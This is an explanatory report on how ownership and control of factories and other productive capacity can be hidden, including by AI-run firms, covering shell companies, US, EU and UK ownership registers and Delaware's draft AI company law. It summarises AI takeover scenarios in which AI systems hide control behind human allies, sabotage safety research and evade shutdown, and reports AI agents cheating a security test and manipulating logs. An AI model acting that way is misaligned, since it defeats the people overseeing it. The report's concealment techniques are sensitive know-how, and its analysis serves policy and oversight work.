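# Hidden ownership and control of productive capacity by AI-run firms

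## What it means to own, control and measure productive capacity

Productive capacity is what plants, fleets, energy assets and data centres could make, move or supply in a given time. Governments try to keep track of it because a rival can convert commercial factories to other uses, including war. Analysts can measure part of it by counting ships, machines and megawatts. Finding out who decides what a plant or fleet does can be harder, because company law lets people hold property through other companies and appoint others to act for them. AI systems that manage businesses add a new difficulty, because the decisions may come from software that does not appear in any ownership record.

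### One factory, four questions

An imaginary factory makes electric motors. An official who wants to know whether it poses any danger could ask who holds the shares, who gives the orders, who takes the profit and how much the plant can make. In a small family firm, the answer to the first three questions is the family, but at this factory those three answers differ.

The only shareholder on record is a company with an address abroad. It is the *legal owner*, the person or company that the law records as holding an asset or a share. It is also a *shell company* because it has no staff or operations. Its sole director is a *nominee*, someone who appears as owner or director but acts on another's instructions. The director takes instructions from a retired engineer who paid for the factory. She is the *beneficial owner*, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless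 of whose names are on record. If she had used a working parts dealer instead of the shell to hide her name, the dealer would be a *front company*, a company that has a real or apparent business and conceals who it acts for.

Most countries allow nominees, and many honest businesses use them, as do money launderers. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) draws on 106 case studies of hidden ownership. It is a joint report by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, which links national financial intelligence units. A large majority of the cases involved nominees. Shell companies were the main device and front companies were rarer. Most of the hidden owners combined some direct control with control through intermediaries. The authorities knew about all of these schemes, so the cases may be a poor guide to the best-hidden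 owners.

If the engineer held only a fifth of the shares, many rules would not apply to her because she would be below their *ownership threshold*, the share (such as 25 or 50 per cent) at which a holder counts as the company's owner. But she and two friends with a fifth each could together outvote everyone else. Some laws cover this as *acting in concert*, which is coordination between formally separate parties that the law treats as joint control.

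The engineer gives no orders. One customer buys the plant's whole output under a long contract and sends a production schedule every Monday, which the plant manager follows. The customer has *de facto direction*, the power actually used to decide what an asset does, whoever owns it. Most of the plant's earnings go to a third party, the firm that designed the motors, as a licence fee.

Accountants have a test for such cases in IFRS 10, the international standard on when one company must include another in its accounts. An investor controls a company if it has power over the company, stands to gain or lose with the company's results, and can use the power to affect its own returns. Power means a current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect those returns. *Returns (paras. BC60-BC67)* (Better Regulation, 2020), which gives the drafters' reasoning, explains that the ability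 to direct inconsequential activities does not count. On this test, arguably nobody controls the motor factory, since the customer directs it and the licensor receives the returns.

An analyst can work out how much the plant can make without knowing any of these names. The plant makes 10,000 motors a month on one shift, but its capacity is nearly 20,000, which it could reach with a second shift and enough steel. *Capacity measurement* means estimating how much capacity exists, where it is and how fast it grows. *Attribution of control* means establishing which person, group or AI system directs a given asset or firm.

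If an AI system takes over from the plant manager and the customer's planners, choosing suppliers, setting the schedule and approving spending, the factory becomes an *AI-run firm*, one in which AI systems make the day-to-day business decisions, whoever owns it. The share register does not change. A search for the beneficial owner cannot detect the takeover either, because its target is a human being. Under the entry *Beneficial Owner* in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook, for example, only a natural person can be the ultimate beneficial owner. An investigator who correctly traces the chain of ownership to its end finds the engineer but does not learn what runs the plant. The accounting test also misses the AI system, because a system that earns nothing is not an investor with returns at stake, even if it directs everything.

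### How AI systems might gain power through ordinary commerce

Several writers on AI risk have described how AI systems could acquire great material power by buying, selling and building, well before any use of force. Their accounts are stories and arguments rather than observed cases, but they are specific enough that we can ask what the firms in each one do, who owns them on paper and what an outsider would see.

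*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" that begins when technology companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and firms that are slow to adopt it fall behind their competitors. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group needs no outside input. Formally, these are still ordinary companies with boards, but the board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, because the firms' real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of trained parameters.

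Outsiders see plentiful, cheap goods. Regulators lose the paper trail when the firms abandon banks for purely digital currencies, and it is hard to make a legal case for harm while consumers are doing so well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and too essential to meeting basic needs for anyone to stop them.

Critch varies the details to show how little they matter. In one version, the banks automate as well, and regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and why. Countries with loose rules still boom, and strict ones relax theirs or fall behind. In a faster version, ownership itself passes to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and payments in a digital currency under automated contracts. Within a year, one DAO that got rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many large real estate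 companies and has robots build free houses, eventually 100,000 a day. Many people don't notice how much of the economy DAOs now influence. Well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers do notice, but too late to organise any opposition.

Unlike the production web, which involves no plot, the scenario in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) is one in which AI systems of roughly human ability coordinate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky leaves aside why they would do this and asks how they would get the means. He first estimates how many copies could run. If training such a system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, then the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever built the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for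 a year each.

People could shut down the places where most of the servers stand, so the AI copies need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference. Human allies, won over with promises, deception or threats, could rent the servers and buy the sites, so that humans would officially own the headquarters. To outsiders, this might look like some people renting servers for quantitative finance. Alternatively, the systems could work from the servers of the company that runs them and fake the signs of useful labour, which might look like a company whose AI is doing profitable work. Karnofsky admits that all this is speculative, but he argues that a large, coordinated population of such systems would probably find some way to avoid shutdown, whether or not it used these methods.

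*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economic power could shift from humans to AI systems without a coordinated bid for power. Firms would hand over hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers as AI systems came to make these decisions better and faster, and a firm that insisted on strict human oversight might cease to be competitive. Humans might continue to own the capital and live well from it while making fewer and fewer decisions, although some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". An economic boom would hide this shift in power from observers.

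In this account, labour's share of US national income, which has been around 60 per cent for over a century, drifts towards zero. That would show a change in the economy as a whole without identifying any particular firm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual accounts, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power little by little. A long stall in the technology would presumably undermine these accounts.

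In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario AI 2027, the industrial build-out happens in plain view. In the darker of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where the authorities waive red tape and AI acts as central planner. The planner in the American zones is Agent-5, built by the fictional company OpenBrain. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and workers take detailed instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Existing factories switch to making robots, much as car plants switched to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War, and a plant's capacity figure always depends on which product is being counted. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, at a pace that would double the zones' economy in about a year even without outside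 trade.

In AI 2027, investors hold the financial stakes, and Agent-5 still needs human permission for its high-level decisions. Anyone could photograph the factories and count the robots, and everyone knows that AI runs the zones. In 2029 the two countries replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, while international monitors watch the exchange of chips on the American side. The successor inherits the distorted values of both earlier systems and kills almost everyone in 2030. People know throughout which system is in control, but this gives them no useful warning because they are wrong about its aims.

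### The claim and the opposing claim

The claim examined here concerns economies that grow about as fast as these. New capacity looks normal there because everyone is building, so the important question may be who directs it.

The opposing claim is that a controller can stay hidden, or can seize a plant after every earlier ownership check has found no problem. The plant itself is physical, and somebody has to build it before anyone can control it.

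Some policy proposals rely heavily on tracking physical equipment. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate all the existing ones. The argument for its feasibility is that only a few companies can design such chips and only a few factories can produce them. Besides counting the chips, the plan would require them to be kept in data centres that both countries can audit.

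The two claims differ on *warning time*, the interval between the first usable evidence of a threat and the moment someone or something can carry it out.

### Who the hidden controller might be

Which evidence to look for depends on who is hiding the ownership or control. A human group that runs its firms with AI wants something from them, usually money, and has to collect it. This gives investigators payments and contracts to trace, nominees who know at least a little, and a person who ultimately receives the proceeds. Investigators already have methods for this, but they cannot count on much help from the professionals who set up the structures. In the cases that the FATF–Egmont Group studied, only four intermediaries had spotted and reported anything suspicious.

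A state may care little for profit and may not need shares to control a company. In AI 2027, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. The transfer would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. An accurate check of ownership the day before would give little warning of this. A state's legal powers over a company, or orders that make no commercial sense, would be better evidence of its control.

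When an AI system runs a firm for its own aims, the firm's documents may all be true, with real shareholders, willing directors and accounts that balance. In AI 2027, the early signs that a system has such aims come from inside the laboratory. Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, gets better at some safety research when a monitoring system adds random noise to copies of it, almost as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about takeover in places where it has no reason to. Company registries don't contain this sort of evidence. If the system works through human allies, as in Karnofsky's story, a search for the beneficial owner ends with a living person and so appears to have succeeded.

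Real cases could mix these types. In AI 2027, intelligence agencies worry that a rogue system might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. The production web fits none of the types well. Its firms compete with each other and no one controls them all, and Critch argues that aligning or shutting down one company or one AI system would not be enough to stop the process. An investigator could correctly identify which system runs each plant in that story and still find no person or AI that had planned the overall direction.

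## Shell companies and the United States ownership register

The retired engineer who secretly paid for the motor factory relied on one shell company and one nominee, and a determined investigator could get past both. Owners who expect a search add more layers of shell companies and nominees. Each layer is cheap to add, but the investigator then has to make another inquiry, often under another country's law.

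### How an owner disappears from view

Suppose the engineer starts again and hides more carefully. She first writes to a formation agent (also called a corporate service provider), a business that sets up companies for clients by filing the papers and paying the government fee. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that a shell company typically costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to arrange. Most buyers have lawful purposes. One agent told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given". If the engineer's agent likewise never asks for a copy of her passport, the police cannot later get one from the agent.

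She then has the agent supply a nominee director, who may know nothing useful. In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok turned up North Korean arms bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and the company's director on paper was Lu Zhang, who fronted for the GT Group, a formation agent. Findley and colleagues recount in their book of the same title that a New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly released her because she clearly knew of no other crime. Everything else the GT Group had done was legal in New Zealand.

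The third layer is a foreign holding company that owns the shares of the company that owns the factory. Police powers mostly stop at the border, so the investigator has to ask a foreign authority who owns the holding company. In a finding quoted by the watchdog group CREW (2025), the US Congress compared these structures to Russian nesting dolls, because each time an investigator obtains one company's ownership records, the owner turns out to be another company and the investigator has to repeat the process.

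The engineer puts a trust at the top of the chain. She hands the shares to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner and must manage them for the benefit of other people. If the trust is discretionary, the trustee decides which of those people get anything, so none of them has a fixed share that could meet an ownership threshold. The engineer can still state her preferences in a letter of wishes, which isn't binding but which trustees tend to follow.

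A circular shareholding has no company at the top. Company A holds 60 per cent of company B, B holds 60 per cent of C, and C holds 60 per cent of A, so an investigator who traces the majority owners of any of them ends up back at the same company. A's board votes A's shares in B and so chooses B's board. B's board chooses C's board in the same way, and C's board chooses A's. The directors can keep re-electing themselves, and the outside investors who hold the other 40 per cent of each company can never remove them. Many countries restrict such cross-holdings, but a ring that runs through several countries is harder for the authorities in any one of them to detect.

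### The international standard and the 25 per cent threshold

Under Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), countries should ensure that their authorities can quickly get adequate and accurate information on who owns and controls companies. Over 180 countries have committed to the FATF's standards. The FATF's definition of a beneficial owner includes any natural person who exercises "ultimate effective control" over a company by any route, with no percentage threshold. Banks and registrars use percentages because they need something they can check, and the FATF offers 25 per cent as an example. If shareholdings don't identify anyone, they should look for control by other means, and if they still find no one, they should record the company's senior manager.

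If five companies each hold 20 per cent of the motor factory, a rule that covers anyone with 25 per cent or more applies to none of them. But if the engineer openly owned all five, an official would add her holdings up to 100 per cent and name her. To stay hidden, she needs a different apparent owner for each company. These could be nominees, or real investors who have agreed to vote as she tells them.

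She needs only three of the five to outvote the rest. The other two can belong to investors who know nothing of the arrangement and make the list of shareholders look more respectable. A rule on acting in concert would apply to the three only if somebody could show that they coordinate. Votes that always match don't prove it, because three independent investors might also agree about how to run a motor factory. Better evidence would be payments to all three from the same source, or messages instructing them how to vote.

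A lower threshold makes this only slightly more expensive. At 10 per cent, the engineer would need eleven equal holders with about 9.1 per cent each, which means six more companies, each costing a few thousand dollars at most. At 50 per cent, a threshold that American export controls have used, three equal holders would be enough. If a rule applies only above 25 per cent, four holders with exactly 25 per cent each escape it.

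If the search for other means of control fails, the FATF's fallback is to name the plant manager, even though someone else gives the manager the production schedule every Monday. The record would comply with the standard, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from it about who controls the plant.

### Buying an untraceable company by email

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how well the rules work in practice. Around 2010 and 2011, posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what identity documents the provider needed. They found the providers through web searches because no complete list exists.

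The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. The baseline version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In other versions, the consultant worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia and held a passport from a country associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the FATF's rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. A provider counted as compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID.

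Findley and colleagues found that 48 per cent of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none. If the many providers who never answered are counted as refusing, 8.4 per cent of the approaches in the international sample and 9.2 per cent in the American one led to an offer of an untraceable company, so a buyer would have to write to about a dozen providers to get one. Among American providers who did reply, 41.5 per cent wanted no documents. Only ten of the 1,722 providers in the American sample asked for certified documents. Providers in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

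Obvious warning signs had surprisingly little effect. In the international sample, the customer from a corrupt country got an offer without identity checks 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for the baseline, though the terrorism profile reduced such offers to 5.4 per cent. Mentioning penalties made providers no more compliant. When the customer offered a premium, the share of providers asking for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent, but offers requiring no documents also fell.

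The experiment measured offers made by email, and some providers might have asked for more before filing the papers. But it also did not measure concealment through nominees, because a provider who accepted a nominee's genuine passport would have counted as compliant.

A repeat in 2020 and 2021 gave slightly worse results. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compare about 5,400 new approaches with the first round, which they count as 7,146. Offers without any identity check rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two pools of providers differed, so the paper's conclusions are tentative. Governments had tightened their beneficial ownership laws over the decade, but these results give no sign that untraceable companies became harder to buy.

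The same paper compares how strict each jurisdiction's laws were in 2010 with how its providers behaved. Legal strictness accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The paper calls this relationship relatively strong, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Among the major jurisdictions, the United States had by far the most important gap between its laws and its providers' practice.

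### The American register

In their first report, Findley and colleagues doubted that government registries could solve the problem. They knew of only one, in Jersey, that held information on beneficial owners, and they preferred licensing and auditing the formation agents. The United States chose a register when Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, as part of a defence bill and over President Trump's veto. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued the detailed rule in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (Federal Register, 2022), which explained that few American jurisdictions required companies to disclose their beneficial owners.

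From January 2024, a company had to file its name, address and taxpayer number. For each beneficial owner, it had to give a name, date of birth, home address, and the number and an image of a passport or similar document. New companies also had to name the person who filed the papers to create them. Beneficial owners were individuals who held at least 25 per cent of the company or exercised "substantial control", which included directing or substantially influencing its important decisions. The second test would have covered the engineer behind the five holders, but the register would have shown her only if the factory had reported her.

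The Act had 23 exemptions. One covered companies with an office in the United States, more than 20 full-time employees there and over $5 million in annual receipts, so most large factories never had to report. A highly automated plant with a dozen employees would not have qualified for that exemption. The original rule therefore covered AI-run firms better than conventional ones, though nobody had designed it to do so.

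The register operated for only about 14 months, with interruptions. District courts in Texas blocked the reporting rule around the end of 2024, and it came back into force in February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American citizens or companies for failing to report, and later that month an interim rule exempted all companies formed in the United States. Democrats in Congress have asked whether a post by Elon Musk prompted the announcement. The Treasury did not answer when CBS News asked about this for *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

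No court forced the Treasury to give up the register. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Act was constitutional on its face, and by August 2026 a request for Supreme Court review was pending, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

The final rule took effect on 14 August 2026 and made the exemption permanent. No company formed in the United States now has to report its owners, whatever its size, structure or ownership, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but only their non-American owners. The three lawyers estimate that the requirement now covers about 20,000 companies, down from some 32 million. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate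 Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* gives a Treasury estimate of about 12,000.

FinCEN also plans a single sweep of its database to delete the information it has already collected on US companies and on anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, for instance because the filing includes a US passport or driver's licence. US companies had filed about 15 million reports.

### The Treasury's reasons and the critics' reply

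The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing, according to the interim rule (Federal Register, 2025). The Treasury concluded that American companies met this test. It argued that law-abiding small businesses spent time and money on reporting, that the exemption would save billions of dollars a year, and that collecting everyone's details indiscriminately would not give the police highly valuable information. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would not compromise national security.

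Critics reply that Congress had already weighed these costs. Transparency International U.S. (2025) points out that the Act's text expressly covers domestic companies. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026. They argue that exempting over 99.9 per cent of the companies the Act covers exceeds the Treasury's authority, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. Land Line's *BOI reporting* says they also argue that a foreign company can avoid reporting by doing its American business through a subsidiary formed in the United States. The wording of the rule supports this second argument. If the engineer lived abroad, she could own the factory through a new Delaware company without reporting anything.

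Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have brought a separate case to stop the deletion. They argue in their complaint that "law enforcement cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny", so the records are valuable only if someone collects them before an investigation starts. Without them, investigators must send subpoenas to one bank after another.

The prosecutors' objection stands because nobody can tell beforehand which companies will interest the police, even though the Treasury is surely right that most of the 32 million did not. This matters particularly for warning, since a record that investigators assemble after becoming suspicious comes late. A stronger reason to doubt the register is that the people worth finding might not have filed truthfully, and it operated for too short a time, 14 months with interruptions, to show whether they would have.

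After the states sued, it was unclear whether the deletion had begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. On 30 November, 19 attorneys general objected to a proposed National Archives schedule that would let FinCEN destroy the records (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

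Banks still have to ask a corporate customer who owns it when it opens an account. Since February 2026, however, a bank has had to repeat the check only if it has reason to doubt the earlier information or if its own risk procedures require it. FinCEN says it must now revise these rules too.

### Registers in the European Union and Britain

The European Union went further than the United States with a 2018 directive that required member states to open their registers of company owners to everyone. A Luxembourg company and an individual challenged this, and on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access because it interfered seriously with owners' privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary. The court accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. Several countries closed their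 registers to the public within days of the ruling.

New EU legislation in 2024 restored access for people who can show such an interest. It also requires registrars to verify what companies submit. From July 2027 it lowers the usual ownership threshold from more than 25 per cent to 25 per cent or more, which will cover four equal holders but not five.

Britain has kept its register public. Companies have had to name the people with significant control over them since 2016, but for years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues found a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Such finds don't show how many entries are wrong, because plausible false names, unlike these, may go unnoticed.

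Since 18 November 2025, new directors and new people with significant control have had to prove their identity, either directly to Companies House, the British registrar, or through an authorised agent. Existing ones came under the requirement in stages over the following year. The check should remove invented people from the register. It does much less about nominees, who are real people and can pass it honestly. To identify a nominee, the registrar would need evidence of who gives them instructions.

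### What a perfect register would miss

A register in which every entry was true, up to date and open to investigators, with no exemptions and no minimum shareholding, would stop the engineer from hiding behind nominees, foreign companies or a trust. But it still would not show that the factory's only customer decides what it makes. British guidance on significant influence or control generally leaves out customers, suppliers and lenders who deal with a company under ordinary commercial agreements. The exclusion is sensible, because without it every supermarket might have to register as a controller of the farms that supply it.

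The American test of substantial control covered some people who gave orders without owning shares, but it applied only to individuals. Who counts as the beneficial owner when an AI system runs the company is a separate legal question.

Even a correct list of owners may not show a change of control. Suppose five unconnected investors each own a fifth of a factory and vote independently. Each then hires the same AI system to manage its holdings and cast its votes. The system now decides every vote, but no shares have changed hands and all five entries in the register are still correct.

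## Companies directed by AI in law: the zero-member company, Delaware and Argentina

The five investors who let the same AI system vote their shares could still dismiss it, but in 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how to set up a company so that nobody could dismiss the AI system in charge. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. The members set out how the company will run in a contract called the operating agreement, and the law gives them great freedom over its terms.

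### A company with no members

Suppose the retired engineer wants her motor factory to run itself indefinitely. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. She transfers the factory, the servers and the rights to the software to the company. Then she resigns as a member. The operating agreement still binds the company to the AI system's decisions, and no member is left to change the agreement or close the company.

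The company is the legal person, and the AI system exercises the company's rights without ever becoming a legal person itself. According to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), these include the rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. The software could also form more companies and put other software in charge of them.

Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this rule is only a default, because it is not on the Act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The engineer's agreement could therefore provide for the company to continue. This argument may not work in states that word their statutes differently.

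Others object that the result is absurd and that no court would read a statute about business owners as allowing a business with no owners. Bayern answers that legislatures made LLC law flexible on purpose and that courts are used to unusual companies. Either side could be right about how a judge would rule, but someone would first have to take the company to court, and a company that ran a factory and paid its bills might avoid a lawsuit for years.

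If a court insisted on a member, the engineer could use a circular shareholding, in which two companies own each other. Knobel points out in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* that the person who sets up such a pair probably still controls both companies, because he manages their bank accounts and signs their contracts. In the engineer's version, software would manage the accounts and sign the contracts.

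### Would such companies turn to crime?

LoPucki, also a law professor, accepts Bayern's construction and considers it dangerous. He calls a company with no human controller an "algorithmic entity" and argues that such entities would prosper first and most in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over firms run by people. An algorithm has no body to arrest, and it can copy itself and sacrifice a copy. He imagines an algorithmic entity that matches hired killers with customers from behind an anonymous LLC and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

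The advantage is probably smaller than LoPucki suggests. Courts can't imprison software, but police can arrest the people it hires and seize its servers and money, which would stop a firm that exists to make a profit. Somebody also has to launch the entity, and a criminal who owned software this good would earn more by keeping control of it than by walking away, so most criminal AI-run firms would presumably have a human behind them. The exceptions would be firms launched by founders who wanted to do damage rather than make money or who lost control, and firms formed by AI systems themselves. Even these firms might choose honest business, which is a far larger market and carries less risk of seizure.

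LoPucki's argument about concealment is stronger. A company gives the software a name to trade under. He argues that American state governments cannot tell which of their companies have non-human controllers because they cannot tell who controls any of them. The email experiments by Findley and colleagues support this argument, since software could have sent the same emails and received the same offers. Opening a bank account would be harder because the bank will ask for a human owner, but a nominee could fill that role.

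An AI system can do harm without a company. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to try to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. A company becomes useful for slower projects such as leasing a site, employing people and buying machines, which an AI system would need to do to build up productive capacity.

Finally, LoPucki argues that states compete for the fees companies pay to incorporate, and that a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. He concludes that this competition leads to no meaningful regulation, so no government could effectively keep algorithms from controlling companies. Delaware, which leads this competition, has since drafted a law on the subject.

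### The Delaware draft

In July 2025 Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft legislation for a trial of AI in corporate governance, according to EIN Presswire's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. The resulting draft, dated 2 June 2026, is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

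An AIC has exactly one member and one manager, and the manager must be an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on them to achieve "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The member puts up the money and is entitled to the profits. The member can also alter the AI agent or dissolve the company at any time. If the AI agent is lost, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. An AIC with no member dissolves, so Bayern's construction would not work with an AIC. The draft does not change the rules for ordinary LLCs.

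The scheme would be a 30-month trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, with up to 24 months for each test. A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would choose the participants, and applicants could not appeal. Under the draft, an AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering financial services, but the subcommittee that worked on the draft has named financial technology as a field it would welcome.

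During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other organisations, not with consumers. Its name would have to include "AIC" or the words it stands for. Before dealing with anyone, it would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has limited liability and that the trial is temporary.

Much of the law on fraud and other wrongdoing depends on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that the AI agent and its company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intends its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an AI agent sold motors with a fault described in an engineering manual it was trained on, a court would presume that the company knew of the fault. For a system trained on a large part of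 the internet, this covers an enormous number of facts. The presumptions do not apply to the member, and the draft does not explain what evidence would overcome them.

The AI agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic signature is enough. The member must keep the trial's records for at least two years after its participation ends and show them to the Secretary of State on request. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence, since AI agents have reportedly manipulated logs in recent security incidents. The June draft doesn't require an independent copy of the log. It also lacks the built-in limits and advance checks on the agent's actions that Fasken describes as part of the proposal.

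The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other requirements, the company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, hold cash or cash equivalents of at least a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and have total assets greater than its liabilities plus that minimum. The draft doesn't specify the minimum. If it were $1 million and the company had $4 million in liabilities, including possible claims against it, the company would need more than $5 million in assets, with at least $1 million of that in cash or cash equivalents.

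If the AIC meets these conditions when it causes harm, the member generally owes nothing, even if the damage exceeds the company's assets. The member is liable, however, if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose.

Another provision may weaken this protection. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. After a serious accident, they could argue that the member must cover the shortfall. But the draft also protects members from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and it does not explain how the two rules fit together.

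### Does the named member lead to a human?

Under the draft's general rules, an AIC's member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. In the trial, however, only an "entity" organised in Delaware can apply, and the successful applicant becomes the AIC's member. The definition of an entity excludes individuals, so the member named on the public record during the trial would always be another business or a trust.

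The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which prevents the simplest chain of AI-run companies, but an ordinary LLC could be placed between them. Suppose the engineer forms an LLC, Holdings, which then forms an AIC to run the factory. If she transfers Holdings to the AIC, the two companies own each other. The draft restricts transfers of the member's interest in the AIC but not who owns the member. Holdings would still be the member, and the public record would still be correct. The ban on AICs owning AICs would not apply, though the committee could shut the company down if it discovered the arrangement and judged it contrary to public policy, and a court might also object.

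Some humans must still give their names. An applicant must name an individual as its contact with the committee and disclose any criminal convictions and regulatory penalties of its key personnel. The AIC and its member must also give the name of a human representative to the registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers for the company. Investigators would have someone to contact, but that person need not own or decide anything and could be a nominee.

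The committee may ask applicants for any other information, including who owns them, but the draft does not require it to. Holdings would not have to tell the federal government who owns it either, because the Treasury has exempted US companies from ownership reporting. The named member can be traced to a human owner only if the committee asks and gets a truthful answer.

The public record would contain even less about the AI. An AIC's certificate of formation must state that an AI agent manages the company, but it may include only six listed items, and the agent's identity is not one of them. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the draft does not require anyone to file it publicly. Participants' submissions to the committee are exempt from public records requests, although officials can share them with other agencies and foreign regulators.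 An outsider could not tell from the register whether the same agent managed many AICs.

### The argument over the bill

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, announced the plan in *Fortune*. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a ban on AI-run business would fail. A legal identity, they say, would make the AI's conduct visible and give injured parties someone to sue. They warn that if AI-run business has no lawful home in the United States, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

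Their argument works best for firms that want to operate openly. A firm that wanted to avoid supervision would have no reason to apply, and it could still use an ordinary LLC or register offshore. Officials could learn much from the trial about how cooperative AI-run firms behave, but it would not help them find firms that stay outside it.

Both the state and Norm Ai have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the framework for industry, and Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media. Company fees and taxes reportedly bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, while Texas and Nevada are drawing companies away. Fasken notes that Patibanda-Sanchez has cited the money AICs could raise as part of the rationale. LoPucki had this kind of competition between states in mind, although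 he would not have predicted the capital rules, activity logs and disclosures that Delaware wants to require.

Critics focus on liability. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thought the most likely outcome was an overly generous liability shield. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, expects the shield to encourage the use of riskier models.

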